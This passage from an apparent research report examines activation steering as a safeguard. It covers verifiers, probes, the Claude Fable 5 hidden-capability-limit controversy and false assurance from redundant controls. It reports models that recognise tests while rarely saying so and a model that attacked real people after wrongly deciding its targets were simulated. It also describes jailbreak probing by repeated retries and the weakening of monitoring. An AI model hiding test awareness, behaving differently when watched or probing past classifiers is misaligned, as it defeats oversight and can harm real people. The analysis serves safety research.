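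A developer should therefore test the verifier on harmful answers from the steered model, and test it again after changing the vector or its strength. The verifier would have to catch all of about 60 such answers to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses no more than 5% of them. If steering leaves 19% of answers harmful, collecting those 60 takes about 315 harmful demands, which is practical.

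Popov and Strigini warn that the chance of catching an artificial software fault may be unrelated to the chance of catching a real one, so writing artificial failures to save effort could give a misleading estimate. They contrast this with hardware tests in which engineers expose a computer to stronger radiation. Those tests produce more faults of the same kinds as in normal use, so the estimate should also apply to normal use. The nearest equivalent for steering is to collect more real attacks on the steered model.

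### Reading text or reading activations

A verifier that checks the finished text avoids the most direct source of error, which is that adding a vector to the activations can change a probe's score without changing a word of the answer. The vector can affect a separate text classifier only by changing the words. If the answer still contains working instructions for a weapon, the classifier's input contains the same instructions the user would get.

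A verifier that reads text can miss harmful content hidden in code words, so it should read the request along with the answer. Steering might also change a model's style in a way that makes harmful content harder to recognise.

Probes on a model's activations can detect problems that are hard to judge from text. When an injection changes only a bank account number, the action may look normal, but Russinovich's probes scored between 0.82 and 0.90 (0.5 is chance) at detecting such a change as the model wrote out the number. Comparing the action with the user's original instructions might also catch the change, if those instructions contain the right number.

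A developer could also run the finished answer through an unsteered copy of the model and probe that copy, so that the steering vector doesn't alter the activations the probe reads. This needs an extra pass through the model, but processing a finished answer is much faster than generating one. The separate copy would not help against a disguise that misleads the model itself, and Mitra's theoretical argument about activations that look benign applies to a verifier as much as to a trigger for steering.

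For a severe harm, the text-reading verifier is the better final check because its miss rate is less likely to change when the developer adjusts the steering. A probe can run alongside it, with the system blocking any answer that either one flags. Adding the probe can only lower the miss rate, but it adds the probe's false alarms to the verifier's.

### Delay and blocked answers

ARGUS adds only 3 to 6 milliseconds of computing per input. BarrierSteer takes 2.4 milliseconds for each token it corrects, so correcting 500 tokens takes 1.2 seconds. A separate language model that reads the text usually uses more computing than a probe.

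A verifier that runs at the end adds delay beyond its own computing time. Chatbots normally show an answer as the model writes it, but the verifier can block only what the user has not yet seen, so the system has to hold back the whole answer until the check is done. If an answer takes 20 seconds to write, the user waits at least 20 seconds for the first word. Checking a paragraph at a time shortens the wait, but the system may then show the first half of a harmful answer before the second half makes the harm clear.

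Because harmful requests are rare, even a small false-alarm rate blocks many harmless answers. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful, and a verifier catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. In a million answers, it stops 95 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones. The ARGUS filter caused a small loss of this kind. When users' inputs contained an attack, correct answers to those users fell by 1 per 1,000 for images, 7 for video and 2 for audio.

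Stricter checks can make an agent fail far more ordinary tasks. Russinovich tested PIGuard, a filter that reads retrieved text, on the model GLM-4.5-Air. No attacks succeeded in 180 cases, but the agent failed 42% of the ordinary tasks it could otherwise complete. CounterSteer let 5.6% of attacks succeed, with no measurable loss of ordinary tasks. PIGuard screens the model's input, so a verifier that reads the answer might do better, but the comparison shows why some developers will accept a less reliable control.

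Stronger steering can leave fewer attacks for the verifier to catch, but it can also make the model refuse more harmless questions. When Tran and colleagues raised BarrierSteer's strength from 0.01 to 1 on Qwen2-1.5B, the success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 25% to 3%, while the refusal rate for harmless questions that sound dangerous rose from 29% to 77%.

What happens after a block also affects safety. The Therac-25 paused after some malfunctions, and the operator could resume treatment by pressing one key. During the Yakima accident, the machine paused and the operator pressed that key. AECL's corrective plan replaced many of these pauses with a full suspension of treatment, and only administrative staff could reset the new shut-off circuit.

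A chatbot that blocks an answer but lets the user try again at once has a similar weakness. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting past the verifier, an attacker has a better than even chance of success within 14 attempts. If steering cut the chance per attempt to 1%, the attacker would need 69 attempts for the same odds, which a program can make in minutes. The system therefore needs to count blocks and restrict accounts that accumulate them.

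The count is also useful for maintenance. Each time the verifier blocks something after steering, steering may have failed, so a sudden rise in the count would warn the operator that the vector had stopped working. Without the count, the verifier could hide steering's failures, as the Therac-20's fuses hid the software error.

For ordinary users, an interlock can fall back to a weaker model instead of refusing, as in Claude Fable 5. This makes false alarms less disruptive, provided that the weaker model's answer is safe to release.

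## How have AI companies used steering in deployed systems?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a visible fallback to a weaker model for three kinds of request: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). For a fourth kind, Anthropic announced something closer to conditional steering, but dropped the plan in less than two days. The plan is the clearest public example so far of a company intending to steer a model that customers use.

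### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

The fourth kind of request was frontier model development, such as building the infrastructure to train large language models or designing chips for them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after the release, reproduces the original text of Anthropic's system card. According to the card, Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective without telling the user. The card named three possible methods: modifying the prompt, steering vectors, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights instead of the whole model.

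Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those figures don't cover how often it would pick the right requests or how much worse it would make the answers. The launch announcement listed the three visible safeguards but not this one, so readers had to learn about it from a 319-page document.

Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 would help other developers build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards, but was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical restriction would also stop people who ignored the terms.

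The card doesn't show whether a steering vector ever altered a customer's answer. Its original description of the safeguard named steering as one of several options, but the revised description no longer mentions it. In a section on the model's welfare, Anthropic says only that the first version of the safeguard "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

That section also reports that, as a side effect, early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, which led to apparent distress in the model. The version Anthropic launched did not increase apparent distress, which suggests the failures had become rarer, though a direct count would be stronger evidence. Anthropic does not say which method caused the failures, so the episode is a warning about changing a model's abilities at run time in general rather than about steering in particular.

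### Protest and reversal

Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes critics who disagree on many other issues. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

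Some of these objections are to the restriction itself, and others are to hiding it. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from building frontier models with Fable, but calls the original method a serious mistake.

Anthropic agreed to change the policy late on June 10, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, and revised the system card on June 11. Flagged requests would now fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, and users would see when this happened. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to develop because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. The company had chosen an invisible safeguard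 because it could target it more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives. It now called this choice "the wrong tradeoff".

The change met only half of the criticism. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

### What secrecy buys

Anthropic's argument about probing is sound, though limited. An attacker who sees a notice whenever a classifier flags a request can keep rewording the request until the notice disappears. The UK AI Security Institute has published an automated version of this search, boundary-point jailbreaking, which uses only whether the classifier flagged each attempt. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* criticizes the policy overall but gives this kind of probing as the best reason for secrecy.

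An attacker who sees a visible notice can tell after one attempt whether a wording escapes the safeguard, but an attacker who has to infer this from success rates needs many more. Suppose Fable 5 succeeds at some task 80% of the time at full strength and 60% of the time when weakened. By a rough calculation, the attacker would need about 80 attempts with each of two wordings to tell reliably whether one escapes the safeguard and the other does not, assuming the usual standards of 5% significance and 80% power. If the safeguard lowered success only to 75%, the attacker would need about 1,100 attempts with each.

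Readers of the essay disagreed about whether this would stop a serious competitor. One argued that a well-resourced lab would study the pattern and learn to recognise weakened answers. Another doubted that someone who had never seen the model's full ability could do so easily. The calculation suggests that a large reduction in quality is fairly easy to detect, while a small one is hard to detect but slows a competitor less.

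The essay also raises the question of why Anthropic didn't use silent weakening for cybersecurity, where misuse seems more urgent, if it resists jailbreaks better. One possible answer is that weakening is better suited to harms that vary by degree. A slightly worse program for breaking into a computer may still work, whereas slightly worse help with training infrastructure does reduce the speed-up that Anthropic was worried about.

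### What secrecy costs

Ordinary users would also struggle to detect the safeguard. A researcher whose request the classifier had flagged by mistake would need the same 80 or 1,100 attempts to find out, and would have no reason to try. Users of earlier Claude models complained about mistaken refusals, and according to the essay, those complaints made Anthropic's classifiers more precise. Users couldn't report this safeguard's mistakes because they wouldn't notice them. The safeguard's scope could also have grown without outsiders noticing.

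On June 10, Understanding AI's writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was visibly downgraded to Opus 4.8. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal response. The same week, a commenter on the essay reported a downgrade while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning preprint. The commenter said the answer was good enough that they would not have noticed the downgrade without the notice.

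Secrecy can also make people distrust a model on requests that aren't flagged. The essay's writer asked friends in AI safety research whether their work would trigger the safeguard, and almost none could tell, because much of that work involves training or modifying language models and looks similar to what Anthropic wanted to restrict. They became reluctant to use Fable 5 at all. The 0.03% estimate did little to reassure them, since their own requests were far more likely than average to be in that share.

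### From a graded control to a switch

As engineering, the change replaced an adjustment to the model with a decision about which model answers.

| | Original safeguard | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| What a flagged request gets | An answer from a weakened Fable 5 | An answer from Opus 4.8, or a refusal |
| What limits the help | How well the intervention works on that input | The ability of Opus 4.8 |
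| How a user can detect it | By comparing many answers | From a notice or a refusal code |
| False positives | Very few, by Anthropic's account | More, at least at first |

Fallback works differently depending on how people access the model. In Anthropic's own apps, requests fall back to another model automatically, and users are told which model answered. Developers who call the model from their own software get a refusal with a category, unless they have opted into automatic fallback, in which case the response shows the fallback. Some Claude interfaces always fall back and record an event each time, so developers can count how often the safeguard interrupts a product.

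Anthropic could presumably count triggers under the original design too, since it estimated the share of traffic affected. But a trigger showed only that the system had tried to weaken an answer. If the intervention was a steering vector, it might have had little effect on some inputs, and the logs would have looked the same as when it worked. With fallback, a trigger nearly guarantees a weaker answer, because Opus 4.8 writes the answer and is limited by its own capabilities.

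This makes the remaining risk easier to calculate. Suppose the classifier flags a share $d$ of the requests it is meant to catch, and write $F$ and $O$ for the success rates of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on them. A person making such requests then succeeds at a rate of

$$(1-d)\,F + d\,O$$

Anthropic reports scores of 29.3% for Fable 5 and 13.4% for Opus 4.8 on the Diamond subset of FrontierCode, a software engineering test. If those scores also held for frontier model development and the classifier caught 90% of requests, the overall success rate would be about 15%. Under the original design, $O$ would have been the success rate of the weakened Fable 5. Anthropic could have measured that rate on a test set, but would have had to repeat the measurement whenever it changed the intervention. An attacker could also have looked for wordings on which the intervention worked badly, whereas with fallback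 the attacker can only try to get past the classifier.

Anthropic can also measure how the switch affects performance. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials triggered a safeguard and continued with Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards.

This mainly harms users whom the classifier flags by mistake. They lose the whole difference between the two models, while a mild intervention might have taken only part of it. More users are also flagged by mistake, because a classifier that people can probe has to flag a wider range of requests around the ones it is meant to catch. Goldman reports that Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. But these mistakes are visible, so users can report them and Anthropic can correct them, as seems to have happened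 with the question about protein.

### Guarantees about inference

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* uses the case to make a broader point about the published documents in which AI companies describe how they train their models to behave. Under Claude's constitution, for example, the model should help as well as it can or else be open about any way in which it is holding back. The hidden safeguard left that training target in place but worked against it at run time.

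Forethought worries more about interventions that a company does not disclose at all than about Fable 5. A company could make an honest model less honest on a sensitive subject, or make an impartial one favour a particular government, and could do so for a single political party or person. These changes are easier to conceal than changes to training because a company can introduce and withdraw them quickly. Once the tools exist, governments could also press companies to use them.

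Forethought therefore proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter answers under particular conditions. It also proposes that they publish a "system spec" covering everything that shapes a deployed model's behaviour, or declare that their existing documents apply to the whole system. Employees could then treat a hidden intervention as grounds for whistleblowing. Forethought concedes that pledges give rather weak protection and wants outside verification to follow.

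Whether such a pledge would have ruled out the Fable 5 safeguard depends on what counts as disclosure. Anthropic disclosed the policy but not the individual occasions on which it applied. Forethought requires disclosure to be prominent, and a paragraph in a long system card would not meet that requirement when the launch announcement left the policy out. But however prominently a company discloses such a policy, users can tell whether it affected a particular answer only if the answer carries a notice.

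The proposal does not rule out steering for safety. A company could state that it steers a model against sycophancy in all conversations, and outsiders could test the steered model as they would any other. Steering that switches on only for some requests is harder for outsiders to test, because they would have to know when it was active.

### Probes and classifiers in production

In the safeguards that companies describe in most detail, one step detects harm and a separate step determines the response. "Steering" in these descriptions can mean changing the prompt rather than editing activations directly. In Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), "response steering" means adding instructions to Claude's prompt when a classifier detects, for instance, a possible attempt to generate spam or malware.

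Google DeepMind runs probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes research on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which informed those probes. The researchers also tested a cascade in which a request passes if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, is flagged if the score is above an upper threshold, and otherwise goes to a language model for judgement. With about 8% of requests going to the language model, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty was wide.

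In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, a flag from the first probe leads only to a closer check. Cunningham and colleagues tested the cascade in a shadow deployment, where it ran on real traffic without acting on it. It flagged 0.05% of traffic, while the first generation of these classifiers had a refusal rate of 0.38%. The cascade needed less than a fortieth of the compute of a single large classifier that reads every exchange.

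People then spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system. None found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is strong but limited evidence that the system resists jailbreaks, because expert attackers working outside the reward programme did find such jailbreaks for an earlier cascade without probes, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

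A newer probe performs well without a second stage. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues describe a probe they trained for Beam, a model made by their company, Reflection AI. Earlier probes usually judged a whole conversation at once, which makes it hard to tell a harmful request from a harmless reply. Alfano and colleagues instead labelled each request, action or explanation separately. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate validation set, their probe detected 93.1% of harmful test passages, while a language model reading the text detected 72.7%. Running the probe on an additional graphics processor slowed the model's output by 0.6%.

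In a replay of recorded attacks on Beam, adding the probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. New attacks would probably succeed more often than this, because the attackers designed the recorded ones without the probe in place. The estimate also counts an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response, so a system that had already shown the user most of the answer by then would do worse.

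Probes have the weaknesses that earlier sections suggest. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the researchers changed the probes' design. None of their techniques did much to reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the defence. But a company can detect these weaknesses, because a probe gives every request a score that people can compare with the right answer. The company can also move the threshold, or change what happens after a flag, without retraining the model.

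Alfano and colleagues suggest that a system could respond to an alert about a harmful request by steering the model towards a safe reply, using any method. Activation steering would then be one option, alongside refusing, adding instructions, and falling back to another model.

### Why Google DeepMind stopped steering Gemini

Steering lost a similar comparison at Google DeepMind. In a 2025 report, Mark Kurzeja and a colleague described trying to make Gemini more truthful with steering vectors. They used BiDPO instead of averaging differences between pairs of texts. BiDPO trains a vector so that adding it makes correct answers more likely and subtracting it makes them less likely.

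In the first tests, on two versions of Gemini 1.5, steering vectors raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by more than 10 percentage points with little loss of other abilities. A team at Google preferred the steered model to one with a system prompt. The researchers still concluded that a product would need conditional steering, because the vectors harmed the model's step-by-step answers on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects.

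Google then updated Gemini, and the new version was much better at learning from examples in its prompt. Steering still raised the TruthfulQA score from 75% to 92.6%, but putting 256 worked examples in the prompt raised it to 95%. The internal team now preferred the system prompt. The researchers also found that one encouraging result on another test had come from reversed answer labels. They ended the project and called its result largely negative.

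The vectors still worked, but they were no longer better than prompting, a simpler method that leaves the activations alone. This result concerns truthfulness on two older models, and the researchers remained interested in conditional steering for specific problems. It does show that after each model update, a company has to test both whether the vector still works and whether it still outperforms prompting. Published methods such as activation capping also have to be compared with prompting before a company has a reason to deploy them.

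### Safety credit in company assessments

A company can use steering without giving it safety credit, and Anthropic's assessment of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suggests how it draws the line. Anthropic treats the underlying model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. It then lists the protections it relies on:

- classifiers that act in real time
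- controls on who is exempt from those classifiers
- a reward programme for finding flaws, and intelligence about threats
- rapid responses to new jailbreaks
- security against theft of the model's weights

Anthropic believes that these measures make the catastrophic risk low but not negligible. They do not include activation steering, which the same system card describes as a tool for testing the model before release. In the plan set out in its 2025 report on ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic likewise relies mainly on classifiers, with more powerful ones running offline to find jailbreaks that the real-time ones may have missed.

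The hidden safeguard could hardly have earned credit in the process engineer's sense. Anthropic was unsure how severe the risk was, and when it described the safeguard, it gave no figure for how much the safeguard would reduce the help a competitor got. The June 11 revisions did not change any risk rating, so either the hidden version had earned no credit or Anthropic thought the fallback deserved the same amount.

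The visible safeguards are also easier for outsiders to test. Anthropic invites security researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws. Researchers can tell immediately whether an attempt has triggered a fallback. A reward for defeating a hidden safeguard would be difficult to run, because Anthropic and the researcher could not easily agree on whether an attempt had succeeded.

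Credit for safeguards still depends on the company's own account of where they are running, and that account can be wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's disclosure, in its August 2026 risk report, that the filters had not covered the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. The company's first risk report, in February, had not considered those platforms. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, but it changed its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low and said that other problems it doesn't know about were now more likely.

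Anthropic could count the unfiltered conversations because a classifier either ran on a conversation or did not. If a steering vector had been running on all 133 million conversations but failing on some, a record of where it was switched on would not have revealed those failures.

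## When does an unreliable control give false assurance?

A log showing that a steering vector was on is easy to mistake for evidence that it worked. A team that makes this mistake may drop another protection or release a model too early. False assurance is confidence in a safeguard that exceeds the evidence for it and changes a decision. The argument that unreliable controls cause it has five steps:

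1. Developers see a control's average effect, which hides the inputs on which it fails.
2. The failures produce no signal when they happen.
3. Developers therefore become more confident than the protection justifies.
4. Their confidence changes a decision about a release or another safeguard.
5. The system can then end up less safe than it would have been without the control.

### From silent failures to misplaced confidence

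Developers can test a control on each input separately before a release instead of looking only at averages. Researchers found anti-steerable inputs this way. General benchmarks are less helpful because they can miss damage to a model's refusals or writing.

Whether failures stay silent depends partly on the system's design. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes the rudder control of the Boeing 737, which had a main slide and a reserve slide. In 1995 the American aviation regulator criticised the design because the reserve slide could fail unnoticed, leaving the aircraft one failure away from disaster for long periods. Mechanics can at least inspect a slide, but an operator who steers a model needs regular tests on known demands, or a verifier that counts harmful answers, to detect failures.

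Even silent failures don't always lead to overconfidence. If a team measures a 20% reduction in harm and claims 20%, its confidence is about right, although it can't say which inputs will fail. The team risks overconfidence when real requests differ from the test requests, or when it assumes that a steering vector works as well on the requests its classifier misses as on requests overall. Developers can also distrust a good average. Google DeepMind's researchers stopped steering Gemini even though their vectors still raised its truthfulness score.

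A company that needs to show a very low risk has a reason to be less careful. Downer argues that engineers value redundancy partly because it lets them demonstrate reliability they could never test. American regulators require safety-critical parts of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, and multiplying the failure rates of redundant parts makes such a claim look plausible.

### When misplaced confidence outweighs the benefit

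Let $t$ be the share of the original risk that remains with the control on, and let $b$ be the share that the team believes remains. A team that wanted to return to the risk it accepted before could multiply its exposure by $1/b$, for example by serving more users or loosening other safeguards. Suppose it makes only a share $k$ of that increase. The actual risk, relative to having no control, is then

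$$R = t\left(1 + k\left(\frac{1}{b} - 1\right)\right)$$

The system is less safe than before if $R$ is above 1, which happens when

$$k > \frac{1/t - 1}{1/b - 1}$$

In the earlier made-up example of safety credit, steering left 80% of the failures but appeared to leave only half in a laboratory test. The threshold is $0.25/1$, or 25%. A team that uses up more than a quarter of the safety it thinks it has gained makes the system less safe than it was without steering.

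If the team's belief is accurate, $b$ equals $t$ and the threshold rises to 100%, so the team can use up the whole gain and only return to the original risk. If the control does nothing, any relaxation increases the risk. Net harm therefore requires either a mistaken belief or a team that gives up more safety than it gained, so it matters how strongly people respond to an extra safeguard.

### Guards, O-rings and aspirin caps

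After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure. He called the reasons common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

An added component can itself cause a common-mode error, also called a common-cause failure. Downer illustrates this with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of disaster per flight is 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four, because the lower chance of losing all the engines doesn't make up for the higher chance of an explosion. Similarly, an added guard can be an insider who helps the attackers, and an added steering vector can undo refusals.

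Social shirking happens when people do less because they expect others to do the job. Don Norman, in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), suspects that it contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently had switches installed upside down even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman also notes that dedicated workers bypass safeguards that get in their way, as when they prop open a locked door. Engineers might likewise exempt their own product from a refusal vector that blocks harmless questions, while the safety documents still list the vector.

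Overcompensation, also called risk compensation, is when people take more risks because they feel safer. It is the closest match to the fourth step of the false-assurance argument. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's main examples, including research finding that laws requiring child-resistant caps on aspirin led to more poisonings because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet.

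Sagan's most detailed example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after a rubber O-ring seal in a booster joint and its backup both failed. The night before the launch, engineers at the manufacturer, Thiokol, warned that cold might slow the first ring's movement into place. Four senior Thiokol managers at first supported a delay, but by Sagan's account all four changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the backup. The cold then made both rings less resilient, an effect no previous test had shown.

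If Sagan is right, the launch went ahead because of a safeguard that could fail from the same cause as the component it backed up. But the official inquiry put more weight on pressure to launch, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan put more on an engineering culture that had come to treat known problems as acceptable. These explanations are compatible, and we can't test whether the launch would have gone ahead without the second ring.

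### How strong is the effect?

Sagan showed how extra guards could reduce security, not how often they do. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that no public data existed on the strength of these effects and that modest changes to Sagan's assumptions reversed the result. Sagan's model of shirking started with one guard who was 75% effective, and each added guard took 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn tried reducing it by 15% or 5% of its current value instead. If any one guard can stop an attack and the guards act independently, the three assumptions give these chances of stopping it:

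| Number of guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition reduces effectiveness by 15% | Each addition reduces effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn finds the percentage reductions more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think six guards are useless. He also gives reasons why more guards might make each one more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. They might stay and fight if they had enough colleagues to win.

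*How a System Backfires* simulated Sagan's three mechanisms. Managers in the model hired guards whenever security seemed too low. When adding guards also added infiltrators and the capacity to supervise guards stayed fixed, security rose and then fell. Shirking alone wasted money but did not reduce security, partly because the model never let a guard's effectiveness fall below 55%. Overcompensation alone did not cause a lasting fall. Managers opened more risky facilities as they felt safer, but they hired guards or cut back when they saw security slip.

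That correction worked because the perception of security among people in the model moved towards the true level, with a lag of six months. A company that relies on steering without a verifier may get no such feedback, so the result is reassuring only for controls whose failures people can see.

Evidence from individual accidents is also ambiguous. Downer cites the claim that an Airbus pilot flew too slowly at a 1988 air show because he trusted the computer to keep the aircraft safe, but notes that the pilot blames a faulty altimeter. Downer has better evidence that confidence in backups can replace training for their failure. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 near Jakarta. The industry had been so confident that the engines would not all fail together that it taught pilots to treat signs of such a failure as an instrument fault.

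### Do AI developers behave like this?

There is little direct evidence about AI developers, and the comparison is imperfect because only the people who maintain a classifier or steering vector can shirk, not the controls themselves. A classifier team, for example, might spend less time on disguised requests because it thinks the steering team has dealt with them.

Sagan's account of why officials add guards applies more directly. After a disaster, leaders need to show that they are doing something, even if they are unsure what would help. A steering vector is attractive to a company under similar pressure because it is cheap, quick to build and easy to demonstrate with a few before-and-after answers.

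AI developers also lack the protection that aviation gets from its long record with similar designs. Downer criticises regulators' safety calculations but reports that aircraft generally turn out to be as safe as regulators predict. He explains that regulators rely mostly on the long records of earlier aircraft and insist that new designs closely resemble them. Fields with faster change and less experience have to rely more on the calculations, and so does an AI company that replaces its models every few months.

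Safeguards affect decisions to release AI models. Anthropic said it made Claude Fable 5 generally available because it had added classifiers. Relying on the classifiers is reasonable if they work as well as Anthropic believes, so this example supports only the fourth step of the argument, that confidence changes decisions.

### Steering as a test instrument

The fourth step is hardest to avoid when developers use steering to test a model, because the purpose of a safety test is to inform decisions. The most important case is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only in tests could pass them and still cause harm in use. Developers can try to prevent this by finding a direction associated with being tested, steering against it and checking whether the model misbehaves. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, mentions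 that evaluators used such steering on Claude Mythos Preview, and argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals to do this work.

Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing a model's awareness of evaluation increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. Models also recognise tests much more often than they say so. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

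Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 shows the same gap. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether the model would sabotage safety research, using new methods to make the tests realistic. Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.8% of ordinary runs, and in 2.8% of runs that began with sabotage already under way. But when the testers showed it real deployment data next to an imitation and asked which was which, it chose correctly 95% of the time. The institute concluded that it "cannot be confident" that good behaviour in its tests represents behaviour in use.

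Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's activations into short descriptions. During an expense audit whose instructions didn't mention a grader, the descriptions included "maybe the grader is lenient", while the model's visible reasoning contained nothing similar. The descriptions may be wrong, but this example suggests that searching the visible text would miss some evaluation awareness.

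UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering a possibility is different from believing it or acting on it, and differences between the models and tests make this figure hard to compare with the ones for Opus 5. The high rate still makes it impractical to compare runs in which the model considered this with runs in which it did not, because 1,000 runs would include only about 40 of the second kind, and those might involve unusual tasks. The more often a model considers that it might be in a test, the more an evaluator needs a way to suppress the thought. In the technical report behind the article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that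 make AI agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

If steering fails to suppress that awareness, good behaviour proves little. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model behaves well only because it recognises tests. Let $w$ be the chance that the steering works, and suppose that a working test would expose such a model 90% of the time. After the model behaves well under steering, the remaining chance that it is hiding bad behaviour is

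$$\frac{0.2\,(1-0.9w)}{0.2\,(1-0.9w) + 0.8}$$

If the steering certainly works, this figure falls to 2.4%. If the steering has only a one-in-ten chance of working, the figure falls to 18.5%, so the developer has learned almost nothing from the test.

Inconsistency across inputs matters less in a test than in a safeguard, because one clear case of sabotage is enough to show that a model is unsafe. If a vector suppresses awareness in only 30% of scenarios, and a deceptive model misbehaves in half of those, the chance of catching it at least once across 20 independent scenarios is $1 - 0.85^{20}$, or about 96%. The test would still show a misbehaviour rate of only 15%, when the rate outside tests is 50%. If the vector failed in every scenario, the deceptive model would pass the test perfectly.

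That failure would also bias disputes about why a model behaves well. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 after an incident in the institute's testing. The reason could be better training or the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. Steering to suppress that awareness could help settle the question, but if it didn't work, the models would still behave well and better training would seem to explain it.

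Bad behaviour is easier to interpret. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the same incident, in which the model attempted a cyberattack on real people unconnected to the test. In replications, the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says in its reasoning that it is in a simulation.

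### Will steering still work on larger models?

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* (2026) argues that developers should prepare for these tests to fail. A steering vector that is too weak lets the model recover and carry on as before, while one that is too strong makes it incoherent. The essay claims that the usable range between the two narrows as models become more capable and may eventually disappear.

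For the essay, Claude ran a small experiment on Google's Gemma 3 models. It built a vector from the difference between "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara, a kind of falcon, and used it to try to make the models call the bird an owl. It measured the damage to their abilities with five simple programming questions. The smaller models gave the wrong answer while they could still program, but the larger ones became incoherent before they did. The three smaller models showed a similar pattern on two further questions, about geography and planets.

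Three facts and five programming questions are weak evidence for a general trend. One reader objected that the method was the simplest available, and another reported that a different kind of steering showed no clear limit in Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters. The writer accepts that more advanced methods may keep working for longer, and suspects that a well-known fact is harder to override than a vague impression of being in a test. But if each new model needs a better method, a method's success on an earlier model is no evidence that the test works on a new one.

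### A positive control

Laboratories check their tests with positive controls, which are samples that should produce a known result. If a virus test comes back negative on a sample known to contain the virus, the test isn't working and its other negative results can't be trusted.

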